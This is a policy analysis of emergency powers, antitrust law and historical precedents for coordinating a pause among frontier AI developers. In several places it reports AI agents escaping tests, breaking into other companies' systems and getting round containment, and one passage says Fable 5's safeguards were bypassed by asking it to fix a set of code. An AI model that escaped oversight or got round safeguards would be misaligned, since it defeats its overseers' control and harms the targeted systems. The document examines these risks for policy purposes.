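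The plaintiffs, who have no leaked emails, argue that the companies made the agreement in public, beginning with an essay by Amodei on 12 September, which the other companies' leaders endorsed the same day. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not need to wait for one. According to Stan, the plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. These are allegations, and a court may find that public support for an idea is not an agreement. But a chief executive's lawyer would consider the case before the executive attended an emergency meeting.

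The presence of officials would not give the companies antitrust immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity from officials' knowledge or tacit approval of their scheme to raise prices. Officials should therefore not ask the companies as a group whether they will all stop. They can ask each company privately to stop, without making its answer depend on what the others do. If they have the power, they can order each company to stop, since obeying a binding legal requirement is not a conspiracy. The *Buist* plaintiffs also accept that companies may slow down individually or ask the government for regulation, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

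Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, but the politics are difficult. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill, according to Gold's (2026) *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, but it had not become law when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

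Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several preferred guidance such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a plan. Such guidance can be fairly quick. In March 2020, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer questions about Covid-19 health projects within seven days. But a business review letter would not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing.

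### The section 708 procedure

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets competitors make a "voluntary agreement" under government sponsorship, which gives them a defence if someone sues them under federal or state antitrust law. The U.S. Code sets out the steps for making such an agreement.

| Step | Who takes it | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|
| Find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or to preparations for it | The president | None |
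| Consult the Attorney General and the FTC, and get the Attorney General's permission to approach companies | A Senate-confirmed official acting for the president | 10 days |
| Issue rules for making such agreements, if no existing rules apply | The same official | 30 days after publication, plus time for public comment |
| Announce the drafting meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official journal | The same official | 7 days |
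| Draft the agreement with the Attorney General and the FTC (or their delegates) present, and keep a full transcript | Officials and companies | None |
| Certify that the agreement is necessary and send it to Congress | The sponsoring official | None |
| Find that no less anticompetitive approach would reasonably work, and publish the finding | The Attorney General | None |

The presidential finding is easy to make. President Trump used the same wording in a memorandum of 11 June 2026 about munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The waiting periods are the problem, because even if existing rules apply, the 10-day and 7-day waits would delay the first drafting meeting by 17 days unless they can overlap.

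In practice it can take much longer. On 27 March 2020, Trump delegated powers under the Act to the health and homeland security secretaries to fight Covid-19. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which already had rules for voluntary agreements, held a drafting meeting on 21 May. The resulting agreement, on making and distributing medical supplies, took effect on 17 August, 143 days after the delegation. The first detailed plan under it, for protective equipment, followed in December. Most of that time was spent on drafting and approval rather than the waiting periods the law requires, so a determined government could be faster, but still too slow to respond to an AI system that had escaped the same day.

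Officials can skip the 10-day consultation and publish the rule and notices as soon as practicable if an event "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure" and the president personally decides that an agreement is necessary as a result. This exception may come too late, because an AI system that had disabled a power grid would qualify, but a warning that one might do so would not.

Section 708 is in force. Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* exempts this section. In April 2026, the government used Section 708 to approve an updated agreement among nuclear fuel companies, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium’s Updated Voluntary Agreement*.

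It is less certain that the section could cover a pause. The Covid-19 and nuclear fuel agreements were meant to increase supply, and the section's heading refers to "expansion of production capacity and supply". A pause would do the opposite. However, the operative text only requires that an agreement "help provide for the national defense", which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. A pause to prevent a devastating cyberattack could plausibly fit. The Attorney General's finding may be harder to justify, because an opponent could argue that the government should order each company to stop instead of using an agreement. The administration would also have to sponsor the agreement, despite having called the companies' request "moat-digging".

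Even under an approved agreement, a sued company must prove that it followed the rules and stayed within the agreement, and that the government actively supervised it. The Attorney General or the sponsoring official can end the agreement at any time, and the companies lose protection for anything they do afterwards. Participants must be "reasonably representative" of the industry, which is a legal reason to include smaller and open-weight developers. The defence does not bind courts in Europe or China.

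The protection also covers steps taken to develop an agreement, provided the companies follow the procedure. This may be its most useful feature in an emergency, because the companies could discuss a joint pause with some protection before the agreement was ready. The government could also avoid the delay by approving an agreement before any emergency, since each one lasts five years and the officials in charge can renew it.

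### Trade secrets, clearances and share trading

Developers will be reluctant to describe their training methods in front of competitors. Officials can hear about these methods in the separate sessions, and a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority commits a crime. In the joint meeting, companies should share only what the others need to protect themselves, such as how an escaped model breaks into computers, but not how its developer trained it. The public can request transcripts of section 708 meetings, though officials may withhold trade secrets and classified material. A federal court can review what they withhold.

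A separate law protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. The protection lasts only until 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It would cover sharing the technical signs of an attack, but probably not test scores or plans for the next training run.

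Classified intelligence is also difficult to share, because some of the people at the meeting may have no security clearance, and a chief executive who has one can't pass a secret to an engineer who doesn't. Officials can grant temporary access in exceptional cases, but preparing an unclassified version is usually better. For example, they can tell an engineer to change every password on a system that night without revealing how an intelligence agency learned of the threat.

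US rules normally reserve full clearances for American citizens, but many leading AI researchers are foreign, including Demis Hassabis, the British co-founder of Google DeepMind. If the government puts a model's technology under export control, showing it to a foreign employee in California can count as exporting it to that person's country. Officials could therefore bar the person who best understands a dangerous system from working on it. They should ask each company which foreign staff are essential and arrange permission for them before imposing any restriction.

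Everyone at the meeting may also learn facts that would move share prices. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are all publicly traded. If Nvidia's chief executive hears that the government may halt frontier training, that is news about future chip sales, and it would be illegal for the executive or any official at the meeting to trade on it before the public knows. Each company should stop those who know about the meeting from trading, and the government should record who was told what and when.

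Listed companies may also have to make an announcement. US rules give them four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide it is material, meaning important to investors. The Attorney General can delay this if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Officials should settle whether and when companies will disclose before the meeting ends, because reporters may notice several chief executives arriving at the White House on the same evening. If rumours start to move share prices, the Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days.

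### Developers have no plan for responding together

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each requires. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that such policies concentrate on prevention inside one company and neglect how companies, cloud providers and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For example, the policies have no explicit plan for a model that copies itself out of a developer's computers but fails to improve itself further, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is. The chief executives might first discuss such a case at the emergency meeting, without knowing how the others would reach a decision.

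Mengesha thinks companies underinvest in joint preparation because each would pay for its own work while everyone shared the benefit. Vague plans also leave a company freer to bargain with regulators and rivals. Uncertainty makes this underinvestment worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, cooperation collapsed when players did not know what threshold would trigger the catastrophe, even among those who wanted to cooperate.

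Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" as a remedy. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts, and those that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond. The proposal draws on similar arrangements in nuclear safety and pandemic planning, but nobody has tried it with AI developers.

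The registry could raise the same antitrust problem as the meeting. If a company filed a promise to pause whenever its rivals did, a plaintiff could call it an offer, as the *Buist* plaintiffs did with Amodei's essay. Companies could more safely file plans that don't depend on what their competitors do, such as which systems they would shut down first and whom they would call. Having these plans on file would save hours in an emergency, but officials still wouldn't know whether any company would stop if the others kept going.

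## What earlier meetings with company heads achieved

In 1998 and 2008, American officials called rival companies together to try to stop financial crises, and within days they had commitments worth billions of dollars. When President Trump met the heads of leading AI developers in September 2026, he got a page of voluntary promises, which were easier to make because no one at the meeting had to give up much.

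### The hedge fund rescue of 1998

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and rich clients. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.8 billion of capital and about $125 billion of assets, mostly bought with borrowed money. A 4% fall in the value of those assets would have wiped out its capital. In August Russia defaulted on its domestic debt, investors around the world sold risky assets, and most of the fund's bets lost money at the same time.

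The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the US central bank that deals with Wall Street, had no authority over hedge funds. But the fund needed help, so it let the bank see its books. Peter Fisher, a senior official at the bank, went to the fund's offices on Sunday 20 September to see what it owed and to whom. The fund estimated that its 17 main trading partners could together lose $3 billion to $5 billion if it suddenly defaulted, according to a 1999 report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. Officials were more worried that those firms would then all try to sell similar assets at once.

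On Tuesday, Fisher met executives from Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan over breakfast. By evening Merrill had a plan for 16 firms to contribute $250 million each, and the New York Fed invited the other firms to hear it. The talks broke off on Wednesday morning because Warren Buffett's company, Goldman and the insurer AIG had made a rival offer to buy the fund. The offer lapsed when the fund's managers said they could not legally accept it at such short notice. The firms came back that afternoon and agreed to a joint rescue.

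Bear Stearns, which processed the fund's trades, refused to contribute, and three firms offered less than a full share. Eleven others each raised their share to $300 million. The 14 firms put in about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund and signed the contracts on 28 September. They sold off its assets over the next year or so and got their money back.

The New York Fed put in no money. It provided a meeting room and an informed view of the danger, and the firms' own likely losses gave them a reason to contribute. The fund's estimate of those losses, split equally, came to between $180 million and $290 million for each of the 17 firms, before any wider panic. Paying $300 million for a stake that might recover looked reasonable by comparison. Each firm would still have preferred the others to pay, but everyone in the room could see who was refusing, and a few more refusals would have made the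 plan fail.

The economist Kevin Dowd argued in *Too Big to Fail?* (1999) that the Fed should have stayed out. In Dowd's view, the managers could turn down Buffett because they expected gentler terms from a rescue that officials wanted. The rescue terms were gentler, letting them keep 10% of the fund and their jobs. An AI developer in trouble might also hold out for a better offer if it believed the government could not let it fail.

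### The nine banks in 2008

Ten years later, officials had money to offer. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, and banks almost stopped lending to one another. On 3 October, Congress authorised the Treasury to spend up to $700 billion. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called the heads of nine large banks to a meeting on 13 October, at short notice. The chairman of the Federal Reserve and other regulators joined him.

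Bank examiners had given officials a fair idea of which banks were weak. Officials knew that a bank taking public money alone would look close to failure and could face a run, so they wanted all nine banks to take money on the same day, including those that did not think they needed it. The inspector general for the rescue programme later criticised the Treasury for describing all nine as healthy when officials privately doubted that some were.

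The amounts totaled $125 billion and ranged from $2 billion for State Street to $25 billion each for Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. In return, the government would receive preferred shares paying 5% a year for five years and 9% after that, and the banks would have to accept limits on executives' pay. The package also included a government guarantee for new bank debt, which was valuable when few lenders trusted any bank.

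Paulson's talking points, which the Treasury later released, also contained a threat to any bank that disliked the offer: "your regulator will require it in any circumstance". Richard Kovacevich of Wells Fargo objected that his bank did not need the money. According to Paulson's memoir, *On the Brink* (2010), he replied that the bank might not like the next offer if regulators later found it short of capital.

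Each chief executive received a one-page form with a space for the amount. All nine had accepted by that evening, and the Treasury paid out most of the money two weeks later. Citigroup and Bank of America each needed another $20 billion within months. But the panic eased, and the government eventually recovered more than it had invested in banks under the programme.

*Paulson's Gift* (Veronesi and Zingales, 2010) estimated that the deal raised the value of the banks' shares and debt by $130 billion and cost taxpayers $21 billion to $44 billion. Citigroup's lenders were among the main winners, but JPMorgan's shareholders lost. JPMorgan signed anyway, which suggests that both pressure from officials and the banks' common interest mattered.

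Officials also wanted the banks to lend more, but the form set no target for lending. The Treasury could easily confirm that a bank had taken the money but had much more trouble finding out what the bank did with it.

Britain gave its banks more choice. It required the large ones to raise capital but let them raise it privately if they could. Barclays did so, while Royal Bank of Scotland took public money. A government could likewise tell AI developers what result it needs, such as proof that no copy of a model can reach the internet, and let each company choose how to achieve it.

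### The White House lunch of September 2026

Officials were under political pressure as they prepared for the 2026 meeting, but they had no deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the meeting. The administration also faced midterm elections in five weeks and local opposition to data centres.

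The idea for an agreement came from the industry. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president the week before, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests, and two people familiar with the meeting said he and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

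Six company leaders signed it, along with Trump:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai, Google
- Mark Zuckerberg, Meta
- Jensen Huang, Nvidia
- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president
- Elon Musk, for xAI, which is part of SpaceX

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended, but their companies did not sign. This matters because officials would need these cloud companies' help to check that developers were observing a pause. Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also attended. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that no European company signed or was invited to sign.

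Trump published the page as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has four points:

1. **Controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, among other dangers.
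2. **An internal team.** Its staff make sure that the controls and monitoring work.
3. **An outside auditor.** The auditor independently assesses the same controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the team and the auditors, and oversee the response to any risks they find.

None of these points requires a company to tell the government anything. If an auditor discovered that a model had been copying itself to outside computers, the news would go to the company's own directors under the accord. The accord also doesn't commit companies to stopping a training run or admitting inspectors.

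The signatories face no penalties for breaking their promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies would police each other, because their businesses were at stake if something went wrong. At another event earlier that day, he promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails", according to Rugaber and colleagues. That promise gave up much of his leverage, because an executive who expected no new rules had little reason to offer more than the accord asked for. The companies did agree to help communities near their data centres, by giving more to local schools or reducing energy costs.

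### What the companies had done by December

Trump said at the lunch that about ten people might form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", and promised to name an AI adviser, or "czar", within days. On 4 October, he gave that job to the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force with Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael and the government's personnel director Scott Kupor. In October the force had no budget or legal authority.

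By the time of the appointment, Ferguson had opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped from tests. The investigation gives the force some of the leverage that the accord lacks. But a company might tell the force less about its next accident if one of the force's leaders could use the information against it.

The original accord had no timetable. On 3 December, 65 days after the lunch, the force met the six companies and they agreed on dates. Stan (2026) gives those dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

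| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

In early December, the government had appointed its officials and the companies had a schedule, but none of the deadlines had arrived. The schedule has two weaknesses. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards they will presumably check. It also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone had examined its controls.

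Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that top developers already had controls of the kind the accord describes before it was signed. OpenAI, for example, had a mechanism to keep its models off the internet, but the model behind the Hugging Face break-in got round it. An accord that asks companies to have controls will prevent little unless someone checks that the controls work, so the audits are probably its most valuable part.

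### A first step or self-policing

Zuckerberg defended the accord as a start that the whole industry could accept. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Johnson called it a statement of principles that "sets forth expectations". The accord's text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (October 2026) that the accord is in many ways a positive step but leaves other questions about governing AI unanswered.

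This defence has some merit. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and Johnson told reporters that an earlier House report on the subject was already obsolete. Six rivals now had the same short list of duties, which a future law could copy. The December dates also show that the government could later make vague promises more specific.

Critics object that the companies are supervising themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing", and warned that incidents like the recent break-ins would become more serious as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation, because the public bears the consequences of the developers' race. Amodei, who had just signed, said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

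The defenders may turn out to be right about ordinary safety work, and the first audits should provide some evidence. The critics have the better argument about emergencies, because companies are most likely to break an unenforceable promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and pausing the most advanced model in the world would be very expensive.

### What made the difference

| | Hedge fund, 1998 | Nine banks, 2008 | AI developers, 2026 |
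|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Officials read the fund's books three days before the deal | Regulators knew the banks, and Congress had provided money | Executives circulated a draft, which officials helped shape |
| Leverage | The firms' own likely losses | Public money, a debt guarantee and a regulator's threat | Little, after Trump ruled out restrictions |
| Ready text | Merrill's plan, with contracts five days later | A one-page form with a space for the amount | A one-page accord without dates |
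| Common interest | Avoiding a wave of forced sales | Ending the panic, though strong banks gained less | Reassuring the public and avoiding stricter rules |
| Checking compliance | The money arrived or it did not | The same, but lending was hard to track | Auditors whom the companies hire |

All three meetings had a short text prepared beforehand, so that cannot explain why the first two achieved more. It does explain some of the speed. In 2008, nine chief executives could accept in an afternoon because the form left them almost nothing to negotiate. Who wrote the text also matters. Merrill's 1998 plan came from a company, like the 2026 accord, but it called for hundreds of millions of dollars from Merrill itself.

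Leverage seems to have mattered more, though it did not have to come from the government. In 1998 the prospect of losses was enough. In 2026 the companies had no comparable loss to fear from refusing, as Microsoft and Amazon showed when they attended the lunch but did not sign. Before an emergency meeting, officials should therefore know what will happen to a company that refuses, and be ready to tell it.

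The companies also need a common interest in the specific action they are asked to take. In 2026 the six signatories all wanted the public to trust AI, and the accord served that purpose. They would have much less in common if officials asked the leading company to stop while the others caught up. Competitors might welcome that request, and the leading company would probably suspect them of suggesting it.

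Three cases are too few to establish which condition matters most, and the first two are famous partly because they worked. A less successful meeting took place between those two. On the weekend of 12 September 2008, the New York Fed again gathered the heads of Wall Street firms, this time to save Lehman Brothers. Paulson insisted that no public money would be available. The firms were prepared to help finance a sale to Barclays, but British regulators would not approve it in time, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday. Officials had used nearly the same method as in 1998, with some of the same firms, but failed because they had not secured British consent. An American agreement on AI could also fail for lack of foreign consent, for example if it depended on shutting down copies of a model in data centres abroad.

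### Where the comparison with banks fails

Everyone at the bank meetings could express the danger in dollars. The firms in 1998 argued about who should pay, but hardly anyone disputed that the fund was running out of money. In a superintelligence emergency, chief executives could look at the same logs and sincerely disagree about whether there was any danger, much as the officials did in the Larkfield example. Officials and chief executives would need to agree beforehand on what evidence would settle that question.

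The bankers were also short of money, so giving them money solved their problem directly. A government could pay AI developers to pause, and the direct cost might be modest. If chips rent for $3 an hour, leaving 100,000 of them idle for 30 days costs about $216 million, a tiny fraction of what the Treasury spent in 2008. But the payment would not make the model any safer, and it would not restore the company's lead if a rival overtook it during the pause.

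Restoring confidence helped resolve the 2008 financial crisis. Depositors run from a bank because they expect others to run, so a believable guarantee can stop the run before the government has paid anything. Trump described the 2026 accord as "a form of protection", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The accord may protect the industry's reputation, but reassuring the public does not make an AI system that has escaped its developer's control any less dangerous. Officials accustomed to financial crises might announce success too early because such announcements helped in those crises.

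A company that refuses to join also does more damage. When Bear Stearns would not pay in 1998, the others covered its share. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a different kind of problem, in which each resident of an island builds the sea wall along their own land. The island floods if the lowest stretch is too low, however high the neighbours build. Preventing an AI system from escaping is similar, because four careful developers cannot make up for a fifth whose system gets out. In a research race, one developer's pause can still help. If the leading developer is six months ahead, its pause could gain up to six months even if nobody else joins.

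The banks' commitments were also soon complete. Once a bank had taken the capital, it could not quietly back out. Developers would have to keep to a pause every day, while their staff and investors urged them to resume. Suppose five companies agree to stop, and each has a 99% chance of keeping its word on any given day. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five are still paused after 30 days is only about 22% (0.99¹⁵⁰). The 99% figure is invented, but a pause that looks secure on the day of the meeting could plausibly fail within weeks. Officials would need to check compliance daily and decide in advance what the other four companies may do if one breaks the pause.

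The balance of power might also be reversed. The hedge fund opened its books because it was desperate, and the weaker banks needed capital. A developer that had lost control of a system or had its weights stolen would be in a similar position and would probably welcome help. But a developer that had just built the most capable system in the world may think it needs nothing from the government or its rivals. The methods of 1998 would have little effect on that company, so officials would have to rely on what the law lets them order it to do.

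## Legal powers that could be used within days

No US law gives officials a general power to order a developer to stop training or using an AI model. In an emergency, they would have to adapt laws meant for exports, war production, foreign sanctions and telephone networks. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026, and Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer in the world within hours.

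### What US law already allows

| Power | Who can use it | Finding required | What it can compel | Speed | How a court could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department | A risk to national security or foreign policy | Withholding a named product or technology from foreigners, even inside the US | Immediate, by letter | By ruling that the department broke the Constitution or exceeded its powers |
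| Defense Production Act: priority orders | The president, or departments acting for the president | The order is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | Filling government orders before all others | 6 to 12 hours to accept or refuse in an emergency | By ruling that the order goes beyond the Act |
| Defense Production Act: information gathering | The same | Officials need the information to carry out the Act and cannot get it from another agency | Records, testimony and inspections | Days, or weeks if the company resists | By refusing to enforce the demand |
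| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The president | A national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes substantially from abroad | Stopping dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | The same day | By finding no foreign link, or that the order restricts exempt information |
| Communications Act, section 706 | The president | War or the threat of war for wired networks, or any national emergency for radio | Closing networks or handing them to the government | The same day | By ruling that the target is not a communications facility, or that the finding is false |

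The government has used export controls, IEEPA and the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power on AI. It has threatened an AI company with the Act's other powers. No president has used the communications power since the Second World War.

The Commerce Department normally changes export rules by publishing the changes. In urgent cases, it can send a company an "is informed" letter, which puts that company's product under export control as soon as the letter is received. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia warned investors that this could cost up to $5.5 billion. Anyone who wilfully breaks the controls can face up to 20 years in prison.

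A company has little chance of stopping such a letter quickly. Congress exempted export controls from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a company would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. In 1995, Daniel Bernstein sued over a rule that required a licence to publish encryption software. Four years later, an appeals court panel agreed that the rule violated the right to free speech. The court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rule before it could do so.

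Export controls restrict who can receive a technology, so they suit a planned foreign release or a risk of theft. They do not stop American citizens from using a model in an American data centre, so a developer whose automated research was running out of control could fully obey an export order and continue training.

Priority orders under the Defense Production Act could get the government computing power for its own tests, or engineers from a cloud company. They are poorly suited to making a developer pause, because companies can refuse orders for things they do not normally supply, and developers do not sell pauses. A related power to allocate materials and facilities might let officials reserve a data centre for defence work, so that none of its chips were available for training. The government used this power in April 2020 to keep masks and surgical gloves in the country, but has never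 used it for computing.

The information power would be more useful on the first day. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used it to require developers to report their largest training runs, their safety test results and how they protected model weights. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a new one could demand the records officials need to check a developer's claims. The parts of the Act that authorize this power and priority orders were due to expire in September, so government lawyers should confirm they are in force before anyone threatens to use them.

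IEEPA is the basis of most US financial sanctions and of rules that restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. If a foreign state stole model weights, the president could bar cloud companies from renting computers to that state and freeze the assets of its front companies. The Act is poorly suited to an accident that happens entirely within the United States. Officials might point to the developer's foreign shareholders or customers, but a judge could find that the threat itself was domestic.

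IEEPA also exempts "informational materials" and personal communications. In 2020, a judge relied on those exemptions to block a ban on new TikTok downloads, hours before it was due to start and about seven weeks after Trump ordered it. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, so it may also reject other new uses of the Act, such as halting AI research.

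Under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, the president could cut a data centre's connection to the outside world, but only if the president could truthfully proclaim a threat of war. This might contain an escape, but the model could continue running inside the building because the section covers communications, not computing.

If an AI system had already spread to other people's computers, a search warrant might work better than any of these powers. In April 2021, a federal judge allowed the FBI to remotely delete malicious software from hundreds of American computers without asking their owners. The same method might remove copies of the AI system, though an American warrant would not cover computers abroad.

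Even a fast court ruling can come too late in an AI emergency. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, a judge ruled against the seizure after 21 days and the Supreme Court after 55. At that pace, a company could lose weeks of business before it defeated a wrongful order, and a government that read a law too broadly to stop a real danger might have a few weeks before a judge overturned its order.

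### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls on a particular frontier model, the first such case known to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Officials feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public that month, and use its hacking skills. Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards removed, for a smaller group of approved users. Dario Amodei had already failed to reassure officials by telephone. He had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

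Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

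Anthropic said officials had described their evidence only orally. As the company understood it, someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws, and this had revealed a few minor weaknesses that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. It conceded that no developer could make safeguards impossible to bypass, but argued that treating every company this way would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

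The government's public account was much less specific. It cited national security and the danger that hostile users would defeat the safeguards. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote of risks that the company had worked with officials to address. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but officials could have checked its claim about rival models that same evening by giving GPT-5.5 the same code.

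CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans among its users, who it said numbered in the hundreds of millions. An internet address can suggest where someone is, but not their citizenship. Many people also use a model through another company's software, so an American firm's coding tool might pass on requests from an engineer in India. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could breach the controls this way even if no foreigner logged in to the model directly.

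On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic reopened access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to safeguards the company had added. Anthropic also promised to let the government test future models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a bypass is.

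The directive led to the models' removal within hours, which is fast enough for almost any emergency. Bringing them back took nearly three weeks, partly because the two sides had to negotiate what would count as a solution. Officials could have shortened the delay by stating their conditions in the first letter.

The directive was also badly targeted. Officials wanted to keep a hacking tool from foreign adversaries, but they also took Mythos 5 away from American specialists who were using it to defend computer systems. The letter of 26 June shows that, given two weeks, officials could write a narrower rule naming the users who could keep access. They could prepare a list of essential users before the next emergency. Nothing in the directive, as Anthropic described it, stopped the company's American staff from using the models for research. If the danger had been runaway automated research,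 the directive would have cut off customers without stopping that research.

The June episode also shows how little evidence the law requires. Officials did not have to give the company a written case or persuade a judge. The lack of these requirements would help if the evidence came from a spy inside a foreign intelligence service, but it also makes a mistake harder to catch. An error over a narrow software flaw cost Anthropic some revenue and caused its customers some inconvenience, but one in a superintelligence emergency could lead a rival state to prepare for war.

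OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after a request from the administration. Although the June order made its review voluntary, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions together amount to licensing. Officials could use this informal pressure in an emergency, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best products overnight has a strong reason to agree to a request.

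### Britain, the European Union and China

| | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | AI Act | Cybersecurity Law and rules on generative AI |
| Who can act | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if waiting would cause serious delay | The European Commission | Regulators, or the State Council (China's cabinet) for a network shutdown |
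| Finding required | A threat of serious damage, an urgent need and no adequate existing law | For safety measures, a "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | A breach of the rules, or a threat to security or public order |
| What it can compel | Almost anything an Act of Parliament could | Records, access for tests, safety measures, and withdrawal from the EU market | Changes to a service, its suspension, or a regional network shutdown |
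| Speed | Hours | Probably weeks | Hours |
| Court control | Judges can strike down the regulations | EU judges can suspend or annul a decision | A company can sue an agency but is very unlikely to stop it |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has found that the UK government lacks the powers it would need in an AI crisis. The Civil Contingencies Act grants broad emergency powers, but the threshold for using them is high, and no government has ever done so. Ministers would have to show that serious damage was about to happen. An AI system that was disabling the power supply would clearly meet that test, but a developer's report that its research had doubled in speed probably would not, and ministers could then do little more than ask the company to stop.

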